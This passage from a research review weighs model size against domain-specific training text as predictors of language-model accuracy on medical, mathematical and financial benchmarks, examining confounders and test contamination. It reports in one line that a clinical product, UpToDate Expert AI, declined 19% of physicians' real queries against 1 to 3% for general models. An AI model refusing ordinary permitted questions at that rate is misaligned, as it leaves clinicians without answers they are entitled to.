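Bolton and colleagues also compared BioMedLM with GPT-Neo 2.7B. This comparison is more informative about training data because the two models are almost the same size, have similar architectures, and were both fine-tuned on MedQA. GPT-Neo was trained on the Pile, a general text collection, while BioMedLM was trained on the Pile's PubMed portion, which is about an eighth of the whole. GPT-Neo scored 37.7%, 12.6 points below BioMedLM. If GPT-Neo was trained on 300 to 400 billion tokens drawn evenly from the Pile, roughly 40 to 50 billion of them were PubMed text, compared with 300 billion for BioMedLM.

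The training data may not account for all of the 12.6 points. BioMedLM cuts text into tokens with its own tokeniser, which keeps words like "thrombin" whole, while the standard one splits it into three. In trials with 125-million-parameter models, the biomedical tokeniser raised MedQA accuracy from 33.05% to 34.98%, averaged over five runs. The fine-tuning also varied; CRFM first reported only 33.3% for GPT-Neo. Even so, such a large difference between two such similar models is good evidence that concentrated biomedical text helped.

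### Small clinical models on hospital notes

Hospital notes are full of abbreviations, fragments and errors, unlike exam questions and research papers, which are written in full sentences. Privacy rules also keep most hospital notes off the web, so a general corpus should contain little text like them. In theory, training on domain text should help most where general coverage is this thin.

Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, tested 12 models on three tasks based on such notes. MedNLI asks whether a doctor's statement follows from a line in a patient's record, contradicts it, or does neither. RadQA asks for the words in a radiology report that answer a question. CLIP asks which sentences in a discharge summary call for follow-up. These are some of the results on the first two:

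| Model | Parameters | Main pretraining text | Adaptation | MedNLI accuracy (%) | RadQA exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioClinRoBERTa | 345M | PubMed, some hospital notes | Fine-tuned | 90.0 | 60.4 |
| GatorTron | 345M | Mostly hospital notes | Fine-tuned | 88.3 | 58.3 |
| RoBERTa | 345M | General | Fine-tuned | 85.2 | 52.1 |
| BioMedLM | 2.7B | PubMed | Fine-tuned | 87.0 | 51.2 |
| T5-XL | 3B | General | Fine-tuned | 86.9 | 56.8 |
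| GPT-3 | 175B | Undisclosed | Prompted | 80.5 | 36.2 |

BioClinRoBERTa beat GPT-3, a model 500 times its size, by 9.5 points on MedNLI and 24.2 on RadQA. RoBERTa, a general model the same size as BioClinRoBERTa, also beat GPT-3 after RoBERTa was fine-tuned, by 4.7 and 15.9 points. About half of the MedNLI gap and two thirds of the RadQA gap therefore appeared without specialised pretraining. However, GPT-3 outperformed the small clinical models on RadQA when they were fine-tuned on only 49 question-answer pairs.

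The contribution of medical text is clearer from comparing RoBERTa with BioClinRoBERTa, which has the same architecture and a similar training method. Each model processed a little over 2 trillion tokens in training, but RoBERTa used general text and BioClinRoBERTa used biomedical and clinical text. BioClinRoBERTa scored 4.8 points higher on MedNLI and 8.3 points higher on RadQA.

Lehman and colleagues also trained clinical versions of T5, a general model from Google, on about 2 billion tokens of hospital notes repeated some 20 times. The 770M clinical version narrowly beat the 3B general one on four of five measures, and a 220M clinical version did the same against the 770M general one. But the 220M clinical version did worse than the 3B general one on MedNLI and RadQA. On this evidence, training on text from the right domain made up for a three- or fourfold cut in size, but not reliably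 for a cut of more than thirteenfold. The benefit is much smaller than the 500-fold contrast with GPT-3 suggests.

"Medical text" is also too broad a category for judging domain coverage, which depends on the test. GatorTron did better than BioMedLM on MedNLI and RadQA, which use clinical notes, but scored 10 points lower on questions from the US medical licensing exam. BioMedLM is eight times larger, which may explain part of its lead on the exam but not its lower scores on the notes. The hospital records used to train GatorTron are closer to the language of the notes, while BioMedLM's PubMed articles are closer to the knowledge that the exam tests.

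### Four mid-sized models fine-tuned alike

By April 2024, some general models were small enough to fine-tune in the same way as the biomedical ones. Bolton and colleagues compared two general models with two trained only on PubMed, using the same fine-tuning for all four. On MedQA, the general models Mistral 7B and LLaMA 2 7B scored 59.1% and 47.3%, while the PubMed models BioMedLM (2.7B) and BioGPT-large (1.5B) scored 46.3% and 40.7%.

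Both general models were larger than BioMedLM and scored higher, but by very different margins. BioMedLM came within a point of LLaMA 2, a gap of about 12 questions, although LLaMA 2 has 2.6 times as many parameters. It trailed Mistral, which is the same size as LLaMA 2, by nearly 13 points. Training on biomedical text therefore appears to make up for almost all of the size disadvantage when the comparison is with LLaMA 2, but little of it when the comparison is with Mistral.

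The study also found that unequal testing had reversed a ranking. Meditron's developers, who built a medical model, had reported 49.6% for LLaMA 7B, which they fine-tuned on MedQA, and 41.1% for Mistral 7B, which they tested as downloaded. With equal fine-tuning, Mistral led LLaMA 2 by 11.9 points. Adding MedMCQA's training questions raised Mistral's score to 63.0%.

Three physicians then rated the models' paragraph-length answers to consumers' health questions on five-point scales. Mistral again came first, with 4.21 for completeness, against 3.92 for LLaMA 2, 3.74 for BioMedLM and 3.72 for BioGPT-large. Mistral's lead over LLaMA 2 on freedom from errors was not statistically significant. These two general models differed much more on the multiple-choice test than in the physicians' ratings.

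### Llama 3 8B passes Meditron 70B

In 2024 Meta's general Llama 3 8B overtook Meditron 70B, a larger model with medical training, on a public leaderboard, according to *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025). Meditron's developers had continued pretraining Llama 2 70B on PubMed articles and clinical practice guidelines. Hugging Face's *The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard* (2024) describes a ranking by accuracy on MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and six medical and biological subjects from MMLU.

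People usually cite this result as a win for general models over medical ones, but the winner was also the smaller model. Llama 3 8B has less than an eighth of Meditron's parameters, so a rule favouring either larger or specialised models would have predicted the wrong winner.

*Llama3 OpenBioLLM 8B*, a model page from Saama AI Labs, lists an average of 72.5% across nine datasets for its medically fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, compared with 64.5% for Meditron 70B. On MedQA alone the gap was smaller, 59.0% to 57.1%, with both models tested zero-shot. Meditron 70B's reported MedQA score elsewhere is 70.2%, so its ranking depends heavily on how it is tested. The table also comes from the 8B model's developer and has no row for Llama 3 8B without the extra medical training.

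Under the scaling law with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the amount of training text alone does not explain the smaller model's advantage. Meta reported 2 trillion training tokens for Llama 2 and more than 15 trillion for Llama 3. A 70B model trained on 2 trillion tokens has a size penalty of about 0.081 and a data penalty of about 0.066, for a total of 0.147. An 8B model has a size penalty of 0.173, so its predicted loss would be higher even with unlimited text. At 15 trillion tokens, its predicted loss is about 0.06 higher than the 70B model's, before counting Meditron's extra medical training.

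The remaining possible explanations depend on what the training text contained, which a token count doesn't show. Llama 3's corpus may have contained better-chosen text or a larger share of text resembling exam material. Even if the share of medical text was unchanged, 7.5 times as many tokens would mean 7.5 times as much medical text. The corpus may also have included the test questions themselves. New medical knowledge is a weaker explanation, because MedQA's questions were already online in 2020. Meta has not disclosed enough about either corpus to choose among these explanations.

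Earlier results had suggested that the problem lay with Llama 2. In *Evaluating the Medical Knowledge of Open LLMs* (January 2024), Abraham and Adams tested 22 models, nearly all of them general, on the same medical question sets. Meditron 70B lost to Yi-34B, a general model half its size, and to Qwen-72B. Llama 2 models did poorly for their size throughout. The 70B version lost to Yi-34B and to Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model with 46.7B total parameters. The 7B version lost clearly to Mistral 7B, Yi-6B and Qwen-7B on every task except PubMedQA.

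Abraham and Adams therefore suggested that medical training would work better on a stronger base model. They also looked for signs that four of the general models had seen the test questions. Two of their five methods raised suspicions about Yi-34B, but two others produced no evidence, so they considered the result inconclusive. Meditron's developers later changed the base model, and LiGHT's *Meditron3 8B* is built on Llama 3.1.

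Testing whether medical training itself helped requires comparing a medical model with its own base model, rather than comparing Meditron with a newer general model. Jeong and colleagues compared medical models with their bases and found little consistent gain in most settings.

### Medical models above a trend line

Kerner (2024), in *Domain-Specific Pretraining of Language Models*, put several of these models on one chart, with parameter count along the bottom and accuracy on MedMCQA up the side. Through the general models he drew a trend line:

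score = 9.226 × ln(24.64x + 665.24) − 25.59

Here x is the parameter count in billions and ln is the natural logarithm. The line rises slowly at first and by about 20 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. All the domain-trained models lay above it:

| Model | Parameters | Score (%) | Trend line (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 0.5B | 0.5B | 37.8 | 34.6 | +3.2 |
| Apollo 1.8B | 1.8B | 45.0 | 35.0 | +10.0 |
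| BioMedLM | 2.7B | 57.3 | 35.3 | +22.0 |
| Apollo 7B | 7B | 58.2 | 36.5 | +21.7 |

Taken literally, the line implies that a general model would need about 300B parameters, 110 times as many as BioMedLM, to match it. Kerner suggests that training on a large amount of medical text filled BioMedLM's limited capacity with relevant knowledge.

The line is too weak to support that multiple. It rests on five general models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. It has three adjustable quantities, so it would fit almost any five scores that rise smoothly. GPT-4's position on the horizontal axis comes from a rumour that it has 1.7 trillion parameters. BioMedLM had also been fine-tuned on MedMCQA's roughly 183,000 training questions, whereas the Apollo models and most of the general ones were given only examples in their prompts, or none.

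A more basic objection is that some general models also score well above the line. The table on the OpenBioLLM page lists MedMCQA scores of 49.0% for Google's Gemma 7B and 48.2% for Mistral 7B, while Kerner's line gives 36.5% at that size. Neither model had special medical training, yet each is about 12 points above the line, more than half of Apollo 7B's advantage. At the small end, then, the line mainly describes Llama 2, which Abraham and Adams had found to be weak for its size, so a medical model can beat the line by being better than Llama 2 in general.

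Kerner's table also shows BioMedLM beating GPT-3.5 on MedQA, 50.3% to 44.6%, but GPT-3.5's score comes from the harder version with five answer options. On the four-option version, GPT-3.5 scored 53.6%, ahead of BioMedLM's 50.3% and just behind the 54.7% BioMedLM reached with MedMCQA's questions added to its training data.

### Mathematics and finance

Mathematics offers a cleaner case of a smaller model beating a larger one, because the models took the test in much the same way. Taylor and colleagues report that Galactica solved 20.4% of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, which require the model to work out an answer, while Google's general PaLM 540B solved 8.8%. Even Galactica's 30B version, an eighteenth of PaLM's size, did better than PaLM. Half of PaLM's corpus was social media conversations, while Galactica's included step-by-step solutions with special markers around the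 working.

Google had already shown that much of PaLM's weakness in mathematics was due to its training text. In 2022 Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues continued PaLM's training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The resulting model, Minerva 540B, had the same number of parameters as PaLM but solved 33.6% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, almost four times as many.

Smaller models then caught up with Minerva. In 2023 Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues released Llemma, a code model further trained on mathematical text. Its 7B version solved 18.0% of the problems, more than the 8B Minerva (14.1%) but far fewer than the 540B one. The 34B Llemma solved 25.0%. In 2024 Shao, Wang and colleagues reported that the base version of DeepSeekMath 7B solved 36.2%, more than the 540B Minerva, which is 77 times its size.

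DeepSeekMath's corpus contained 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from the web, about three times as much as Minerva's. DeepSeekMath also started from a model trained on code and came two years later. All these scores come from prompting with a few worked examples, so fine-tuning on the test's own questions does not explain DeepSeekMath's win, though it might explain BioMedLM's. Minerva also had specialised training, so the result shows that a small specialist with more and perhaps better domain text can beat a much larger specialist with less.

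DeepSeek later applied the reinforcement-learning method from that work to R1, a general reasoning model with 671B total parameters. R1 scored 97.3% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, higher than the small specialist models had scored on the benchmark.

In finance, a smaller specialised model at first beat a larger general one, but a general model took the lead within months. Wu, Irsoy and colleagues (2023) trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50B parameters, on 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text. It scored 43.4% on ConvFinQA, a test of numerical questions about company reports, while BLOOM, a general model with 176B parameters, scored 36.3%.

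Later in 2023, Li, Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the same benchmark and obtained 76.5% without worked examples. GPT-4 is probably much larger than BloombergGPT, but OpenAI has not published its size. Its corpus and later training also differed from BloombergGPT's in ways that nobody outside OpenAI can measure. Bloomberg did not release BloombergGPT, so other researchers had to rely on its published scores.

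### General frontier models against clinical products in 2026

In June 2026 researchers at NYU Langone Health published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* between three general models and two products that doctors use to look up clinical questions. One product, OpenEvidence, is a language model service trained on medical literature. The other is UpToDate Expert AI. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, gives the results:

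| System | MedQA, 500 questions (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' own queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Gemini answered 39 more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, but Claude answered only three more, a difference that could easily be chance. The gaps are much larger on HealthBench, which grades written answers against criteria set by physicians. For the last column, twelve physicians rated answers to 100 anonymised queries from hospital staff without knowing which system had produced each answer. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of those queries, compared with 1 to 3% for the general models.

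*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that peer reviewers raised the problem of contamination in the two public benchmarks, and that the NYU researchers added the real queries in response. OpenEvidence repeated that criticism, demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. The researchers stood by their work and said they had followed the disclosure rules. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce it. Two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, thought the physicians' ratings were the most convincing part of the study, although Ghassemi also expected fluent, conversational answers to help the general models.

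*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) provides contrary evidence, ranking OpenEvidence first on every aspect its reviewers rated. This is probably the preprint Spichak describes, in which OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians. If so, it deserves less weight than an independent study, but it still shows that the order can change with the questions and the raters.

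The NYU comparison is weak evidence about size because none of the five systems has a published parameter count. The clinical products are also complete services that may look up documents before answering, and nobody outside the companies knows which models they run on. The NYU team suspected that larger training corpora and faster development cycles had helped the general models. Size may have helped too, but the team could not separate these explanations. They also warned that the ranking might differ in narrow specialties and local hospital workflows.

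### What one pair can show

Each of these contests changed several things along with size:

| Pair, winner first | Training text | Conditions of the test | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedLM 2.7B, Galactica 120B | 300 billion tokens of PubMed; a 106-billion-token science corpus | Fine-tuned; zero-shot | 2022; 2022 |
| BioClinRoBERTa 345M, GPT-3 175B | About 2.1 trillion tokens, biomedical and clinical; undisclosed | Fine-tuned; prompted | 2020; 2022 |
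| Mistral 7B, BioMedLM 2.7B | Undisclosed; PubMed only | Both fine-tuned alike | 2023; 2022 |
| Llama 3 8B, Meditron 70B | Over 15 trillion general tokens; 2 trillion plus medical text | Same leaderboard | 2024; 2023 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, Minerva 540B | 120 billion mathematical tokens on a code model; 38.5 billion on PaLM | Both with worked examples | 2024; 2022 |
| GPT-4, BloombergGPT 50B | Undisclosed; about half financial | Zero-shot; with worked examples | 2023; 2023 |
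| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenEvidence | Undisclosed for both | Same questions; a model against a service | 2026; 2026 |

Llama 3 8B and DeepSeekMath 7B are the more convincing counterexamples to the claim that the larger model always scores higher. BioMedLM is less convincing because the larger model it was compared with had no fine-tuning. Each pair gives only one difference in score, which any of the differences in the table could have produced, so a pair cannot show how much each one contributed.

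In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones, with MedGemma-27B the exception. Because the models also differed in generation and training scale, the paper does not conclude that medical fine-tuning is ineffective.

A comparison is more informative when the two models differ in fewer ways. BioMedLM and GPT-Neo are the same size and similar in most other respects, as are BioClinRoBERTa and RoBERTa. These comparisons are less dramatic than those in the table, but both support a benefit from domain text, at least for fine-tuned models with 2.7B parameters or fewer. Comparing PaLM with Minerva extends that evidence to 540B parameters in mathematics.

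Even in a careful comparison, the result depends on which larger model is chosen. BioMedLM, for example, nearly tied with LLaMA 2 but lost heavily to Mistral. Researchers and journalists also have more reason to write about a small model that beats a much larger one than about one that loses as expected. The number of well-known upsets therefore does not show how often smaller models win. Estimating that requires a sample of models chosen without regard to their results.

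## Surveys of many models on medical examinations

A survey gives many models the same examination, so it includes expected results as well as surprising ones. In five studies published in 2026, researchers tested between 14 and 172 models per study on medical questions in Chinese, English or Italian. Larger models nearly always scored higher than smaller ones in the same family, but how well size predicted accuracy across families depended heavily on the exam.

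### Traditional Chinese medicine

*TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) tested 29 models on 38,279 questions from licensing examinations in traditional Chinese medicine, which has its own theory of disease, drugs and literature. Each question has five options, so guessing scores about 20% on those with one correct answer. About 6% of the questions have several correct answers, and a model had to pick exactly the right set. The models could write at most 16 tokens per answer, which leaves no room to reason in writing, so the test mainly measures what a model can recall immediately.

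| Family | Developer | Accuracy by model size (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | Alibaba | 0.5B: 24.0; 1.8B: 38.5; 4B: 49.9; 7B: 61.2; 14B: 67.9 |
| Qwen2 | Alibaba | 0.5B: 35.2; 1.5B: 60.8; 7B: 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 0.5B: 29.8; 1.5B: 52.3; 3B: 59.3; 7B: 71.6; 14B: 78.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 0.8B: 36.8; 2B: 50.8; 4B: 67.4; 9B: 75.0 |
| Gemma 2 | Google | 2B: 25.1; 9B: 36.9 |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 0.27B: 19.0; 1B: 23.8; 4B: 30.2; 12B: 39.6 |
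| Gemma 4 | Google | 5B: 33.4; 8B: 44.7 |
| OLMo 2 | Allen Institute for AI | 1B: 21.1; 7B: 24.4; 13B: 26.3 |
| OLMo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | 7B: 26.8 |

Accuracy rose with every increase in size in all eight families that have more than one model, though OLMo 2 gained only five points from a ninefold increase. But Qwen2 1.5B beat Gemma 3 12B by 21 points with an eighth of the parameters. Every other Qwen model of 1.5B parameters or more also beat Gemma 3 12B, except Qwen1.5 1.8B, which scored a point lower.

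A straight line fitted to these 29 scores against the logarithm of parameter count has an R² of 0.24, so size alone accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Whether a model is a Qwen accounts for 46% by itself, and the two together account for 81%. The 81% is somewhat inflated, because the split between Qwen and the rest was chosen after the results were known. Still, parameter count predicted the scores well only when the developer was also taken into account.

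Extra parameters also helped some developers' models more than others. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 31 points among the Qwen models and about 10 among the rest. This is consistent with larger models storing more of a subject only when their training text covers it. The weaker models also score close to the guessing rate, where additional knowledge may barely raise the score.

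### Chinese text or leaked questions

Huang and colleagues think the most likely explanation for Qwen's lead is the pretraining corpus, since the families that did well were trained on far more Chinese text. This is plausible, but they did not inspect the corpora behind Qwen or Gemma, which the two companies have not published. More Chinese text could also improve both a model's knowledge of the subject and its ability to read Chinese exam questions, and the study doesn't separate these effects.

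Leaked questions could also explain Qwen's lead. Huang and colleagues took some of their questions from a web-crawled archive of past exam papers, and Alibaba's crawls may well have picked up the same pages. The rest came from an in-house collection of practice examinations. If leakage were the main cause, Qwen's lead should be larger on the archive questions than on the in-house ones, but Huang and colleagues don't report scores by source.

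The paper does have some indirect evidence of memorisation. Three licensed practitioners answered each of 4,801 questions, and all three were wrong on 616 of them. Qwen2 7B scored 87.3% on those 616, slightly above its 86.7% on the full set. Memorising the answer key would produce this pattern, because answers to hard questions are no harder to remember than answers to easy ones. If some of the keyed answers are wrong, matching them that often would suggest memorisation even more strongly.

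But accuracy was about as flat across difficulty levels for the other 28 models, including those scoring near 20%, which can't have memorised much. Gemma 3 12B scored between 39% and 43% at every level, from the questions practitioners rated easiest to those they rated hardest. The practitioners may have found different questions hard than the models did. They spent a median of 23.5 seconds on a question and did worst on regulations, which mostly have to be learned by heart. The flat pattern is therefore only weak evidence of leakage.

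Qwen2 7B scored nearly 12 points higher on the 4,801 questions given to practitioners than on the full set, while Gemma 3 12B scored only about one point higher. This pattern is just as ambiguous. The smaller set might contain more questions that had circulated online. It might also contain fewer defective questions, which would help a strong model more than a weak one.

The two explanations are hard to separate even in principle, because a crawl with more Chinese pages will contain both more textbooks and more exam-preparation sites. The distinction matters a lot to a patient asking about a prescription, but it matters less for whether size predicts scores, because the inversion comes from the training data under either explanation.

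The results are also evidence against using a model's release date to predict its accuracy. Qwen2 beat the newer Qwen2.5 at all three sizes they share, by 5.4 points at 0.5B, 8.5 at 1.5B and 3.4 at 7B. Qwen2.5 has the top score in the survey only because it comes in a 14B version and Qwen2 doesn't. Alibaba reported enlarging its training corpus from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens between the two generations, so scores at the shared sizes fell despite the additional text. The added text may have been mostly about subjects other than medicine, or changes in later stages of training may have lowered the scores.

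### Smaller and larger models from the same provider

Every developer's corpus probably covers general medicine in English well. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers, plus two open models of known size, on four medical tests. They also tried withholding the options and asking models to reconstruct the questions, but only their multiple-choice results matter for now.

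The larger model led by 8.7 points on average over all 3,076 questions. Its lead was 13.4 points on MedBullets, 10.8 on MedMCQA and 8.8 on MedQA, but only 1.3 on PubMedQA. PubMedQA depends less on memory and leaves little room for improvement. The best PubMedQA score in 2026 was 81.6%, and GPT-4 had reached 81.2% in 2023.

The 8.7-point average probably overstates the effect of size. The biggest lead, 18.7 points, was Meta's, and its two models belong to different generations. OpenAI's and Alibaba's larger models are both newer than the smaller ones they were paired with. With open models of known size in their place, the average lead fell to 7.2 points. Restricting the comparison to pairs from one generation, and replacing the OpenAI and Alibaba models in the same way, leaves five:

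| Pair | Total parameters | Active parameters | Larger model's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B and 35B | 9B; 35B | 9B; 3B | 4.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | 21B; 117B | 3.6B; 5.1B | 6.1 |
| MedGemma 4B and 27B | 4B; 27B | 4B; 27B | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | 284B; 1,600B | 13B; 49B | 0.0 |
| Ministral 8B and Mistral Large 3 | 8B; 675B | 8B; 41B | 10.4 |

The average lead in these five pairs is 5.5 points. The MedGemma row is the least certain, because a third-party service ran those two models and there are doubts about the scores. The Qwen figure is for both models with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on for the 9B model alone cut the 35B model's lead to 1.4 points, closing about two thirds of the gap between two models that differ fourfold in size.

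Total parameters predicted these results better than active parameters. Qwen 3.5 35B scored higher than the 9B model while using a third as many parameters per token. GPT-OSS 120B scored six points higher than the smaller GPT-OSS model with 1.4 times as many active parameters. Across the twelve models with published sizes, accuracy on all four tests has an R² of about 0.43 against the logarithm of total parameters, compared with 0.16 for active parameters. Twelve models are too few for much confidence in either number, but the stronger relationship with total parameters is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that mixture-of-experts models store nearly as much as dense models of the same total size.

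DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro tied at 86.8%. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe V4 Flash as a speed-optimised variant rather than a substantially smaller model, although by their own figures it has less than a fifth of V4 Pro's parameters. A ceiling effect may be hiding a difference between the two. The twelve main models all missed the same 107 questions, many of which seem to have faulty or disputable answer keys, and the four best models had overlapping confidence intervals on every test.

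Among the larger models of the six pairs, MedQA scores differed by at most 5.9 points, while the smaller models ranged from 67.5% for Llama 3.1 8B to 94.0% for V4 Flash. Counting V4 Flash as a smaller model inflates that range, since it has 284B parameters, but Qwen 3.5 9B still beat Llama 3.1 8B by 24.4 points at nearly the same size. That gap exceeds the MedQA lead of any provider's larger model over its smaller one, the widest of which was Meta's at 22.4 points. A hospital running Llama 3.1 8B on its own computers would therefore have gained more accuracy on MedQA by switching to Qwen 3.5 9B than by moving to Meta's larger model. The two small models were released 20 months apart, so better training methods probably explain part of the difference.

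Qwen 3.5 9B's 3.1-point win over Mistral Large 3 on MedQA looks less impressive in this context. Mistral Large 3 led by 6.7 points on MedMCQA, about 3.6 standard errors, which is stronger statistical evidence than the MedQA result. It also led by five points on MedBullets, but with only 303 questions, that lead could be due to chance. MedMCQA's short factual questions favour models that can store more facts, because a model can't easily work out a fact it hasn't stored.

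Qwen 3.5 9B could make up for some missing knowledge by reasoning at length. It ran in its thinking mode and used 17.6 million tokens on the four tests, while Mistral Large 3 used 5.2 million. Longer reasoning would help more with MedQA's long patient cases than with MedMCQA's short questions. But it doesn't explain why the Qwen model scored 14.7 points lower on MedBullets than on MedQA, since MedBullets also consists of long cases. Mistral Large 3 scored only 6.6 points lower. MedQA's questions have been online for longer, so greater exposure to them in training is another possible reason for the Qwen model's higher score on that test. Because the leading model varies by test, the MedQA result is poor evidence that the smaller model has more medical knowledge.

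### The two DeepSeek-R1 models

The largest of the five surveys, *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), tested 172 open models on 326,100 questions in 93 datasets, nearly all from Chinese examinations for doctors at four levels of seniority. A smaller model outscored a larger one in what looks like the same family. DeepSeek-R1 with 671B parameters averaged 76.0%, while the 70B model of the same name averaged 81.8% and came first overall. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.0 to 7.6 points, so chance is not a good explanation.

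The name is misleading, however, because DeepSeek made the 70B model by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. It fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on solutions that the 671B model had generated. The two models therefore differ in pretraining corpus and architecture as well as size. Bi and colleagues treat them as one family and suggest that this way of training may have an optimal size, beyond which more parameters stop helping. The comparison can't support that, because it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

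Among the other R1 models, accuracy rises with size, from 58.3% at 7B to 69.5% at 8B, 76.1% at 14B and 79.0% at 32B. These are also distilled models built on earlier models or those of other developers, so even this series does not isolate the effect of size.

The test procedure may also have lowered the 671B model's score. Bi and colleagues stopped every response at 2,048 tokens. R1 models write out their reasoning, often at length, before they answer, and a response cut off before the model had chosen an option counted as wrong. The 70B model had the same limit, but a student model can write shorter solutions than its teacher, and the researchers did not record how often each model reached the limit.

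The results by level of examination partly fit this explanation. The 70B model's advantage came mostly from the 32 examinations for chief physicians, the most senior grade. It scored higher on all 32, by an average of 13.3 points. These questions are longer than those in the basic licensing examinations, and models tend to reason at greater length on harder questions. The 671B model scored 3.7 points higher on the basic licensing examinations. It also scored slightly higher on the US licensing questions, 97.0% to 95.5%, even though those questions are also long.

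Bi and colleagues report that 99.2% of the R1 models' answers had the required format, which is evidence against the time-out explanation because an answer cut off in mid-reasoning would not have that format. R1 comes in seven sizes, so even if every badly formatted answer had come from the 671B model, that would be about 5.6% of its answers, a little less than the gap. If the 99.2% figure is accurate, the time limit can explain only part of the inversion, unless the 671B model also lost accuracy by shortening its reasoning.

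Other results cast more doubt on the procedure. Llama 3.1 405B scored 95.0% on the US questions but only 52.0% on the Chinese examinations. R1 70B, a fine-tuned Llama a sixth the size, scored 81.5% on the same Chinese examinations. Fine-tuning on R1's solutions could hardly have taught it that much Chinese medicine. Llama may already have had the knowledge but needed to reason at length to use it, or the scoring may have put models without reasoning training at a disadvantage. Qwen2.5 models averaged 42.1% in this survey, though Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.6% on Huang and colleagues' Chinese questions when allowed to write very little. The examinations differ, but 42.1% is still oddly low for general Chinese models.

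Bi and colleagues report that reasoning-trained models beat general ones by 20 to 40 points. Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning, with 14B parameters, averaged 73.1% and outscored Llama 3.1 405B, a model nearly thirty times its size. This advantage disappears on the US questions, where the two are half a point apart. The gap comes from an exam in a language that Llama's corpus covers less well and from a procedure that may favour reasoning models.

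### Size classes in English-language tests

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models on 19 tests with checkable answers, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. It summarised each model's results as a win rate, which measures how the model does against the others. A win rate shows a model's rank more reliably than the size of the gap between it and the next model, and it can't be compared with a percentage of correct answers.

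The average win rate rose with size class, from 0.373 for tiny models to 0.455 for small, 0.502 for medium and 0.546 for large. Commercial models of undisclosed size averaged 0.645. Qwen3's 4B, 14B and 30B reasoning models each beat the average of the class above theirs. IBM's Granite 4.0H Tiny and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B Instruct, both classed as small, scored below the tiny average, and Hermes 4 70B, classed as large, scored below the medium average.

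The paper's list of exceptions is not entirely reliable. AntAngelMed 100B, a medical model, has a win rate of 0.489 in the list, well below the average for large models, but 0.552 in the full ranking, slightly above that average. Figures for several other models also differ between the list and the ranking, though mostly by much less.

The full ranking includes ten lines of models with several sizes each, and in nine of them win rate rises with each increase in total size. Qwen3's reasoning models, for example, go from 0.489 at 4B to 0.502 at 8B, 0.537 at 14B, 0.559 at 30B and 0.603 at 235B. The exception is DASD, whose 4B model scored 0.453 and whose 30B model scored 0.408. The 30B model hit the 32,000-token limit on 8% of its answers, so the limit may have contributed to this inversion too. The 30B model also has only 3B active parameters.

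Longer reasoning could make up for much of a difference in model size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models let users set how much the model reasons before answering. Raising the setting from low to high increased GPT-OSS 20B's score from 0.482 to 0.536, close to the 0.552 that GPT-OSS 120B reached on low. The comparison between the 20B model's two settings has unusually few confounders, because its weights and training data were the same at both.

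The benefit of size also varied widely between tests. On the easiest part of MedConceptsQA, a test of medical codes, large models averaged 95% and tiny ones 41%. On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the 19 tests, the gap was only 14 points, and large models scored about 29%. This fits the S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues found for recall of scholarly references, in which extra size helps most with things a model is close to knowing. The gap was between 17 and 30 points on LongHealth, which supplies long patient records to search and, like PubMedQA, relies less on memory.

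### Unpublished Italian examinations

Most of these tests are online, so any of the scores could include some remembered answers. Buonocore, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist large language models in a specialized world*, reduced that risk by using questions from a consortium that writes Italy's national medical examinations and had not published them. The set has 3,301 questions for admission to medical school, 6,696 for the medical licence and 966 for admission to specialist training. They tested 37 models available by August 2024 and grouped them by active parameters:

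| Size class | Average accuracy (%) | Best accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1B | 12.8 | 15.4 | 2.6 |
| Over 1B to 5B | 30.3 | 57.2 | 26.9 |
| Over 5B to 10B | 47.3 | 76.2 | 28.9 |
| Over 10B to 50B | 78.2 | 84.2 | 6.0 |
| Over 50B to 100B | 86.8 | 90.9 | 4.1 |
| Over 100B | 85.9 | 91.3 | 5.4 |

The smallest models scored worse than guessing because they often failed to name an option. Among larger models, average accuracy rose steeply up to 50B parameters and then leveled off. Buonocore and colleagues conclude that size was the most important factor. Fits of the best score to the logarithm of size reportedly gave R² values of 0.77 and 0.69, far above the 0.24 for all of Huang and colleagues' models.

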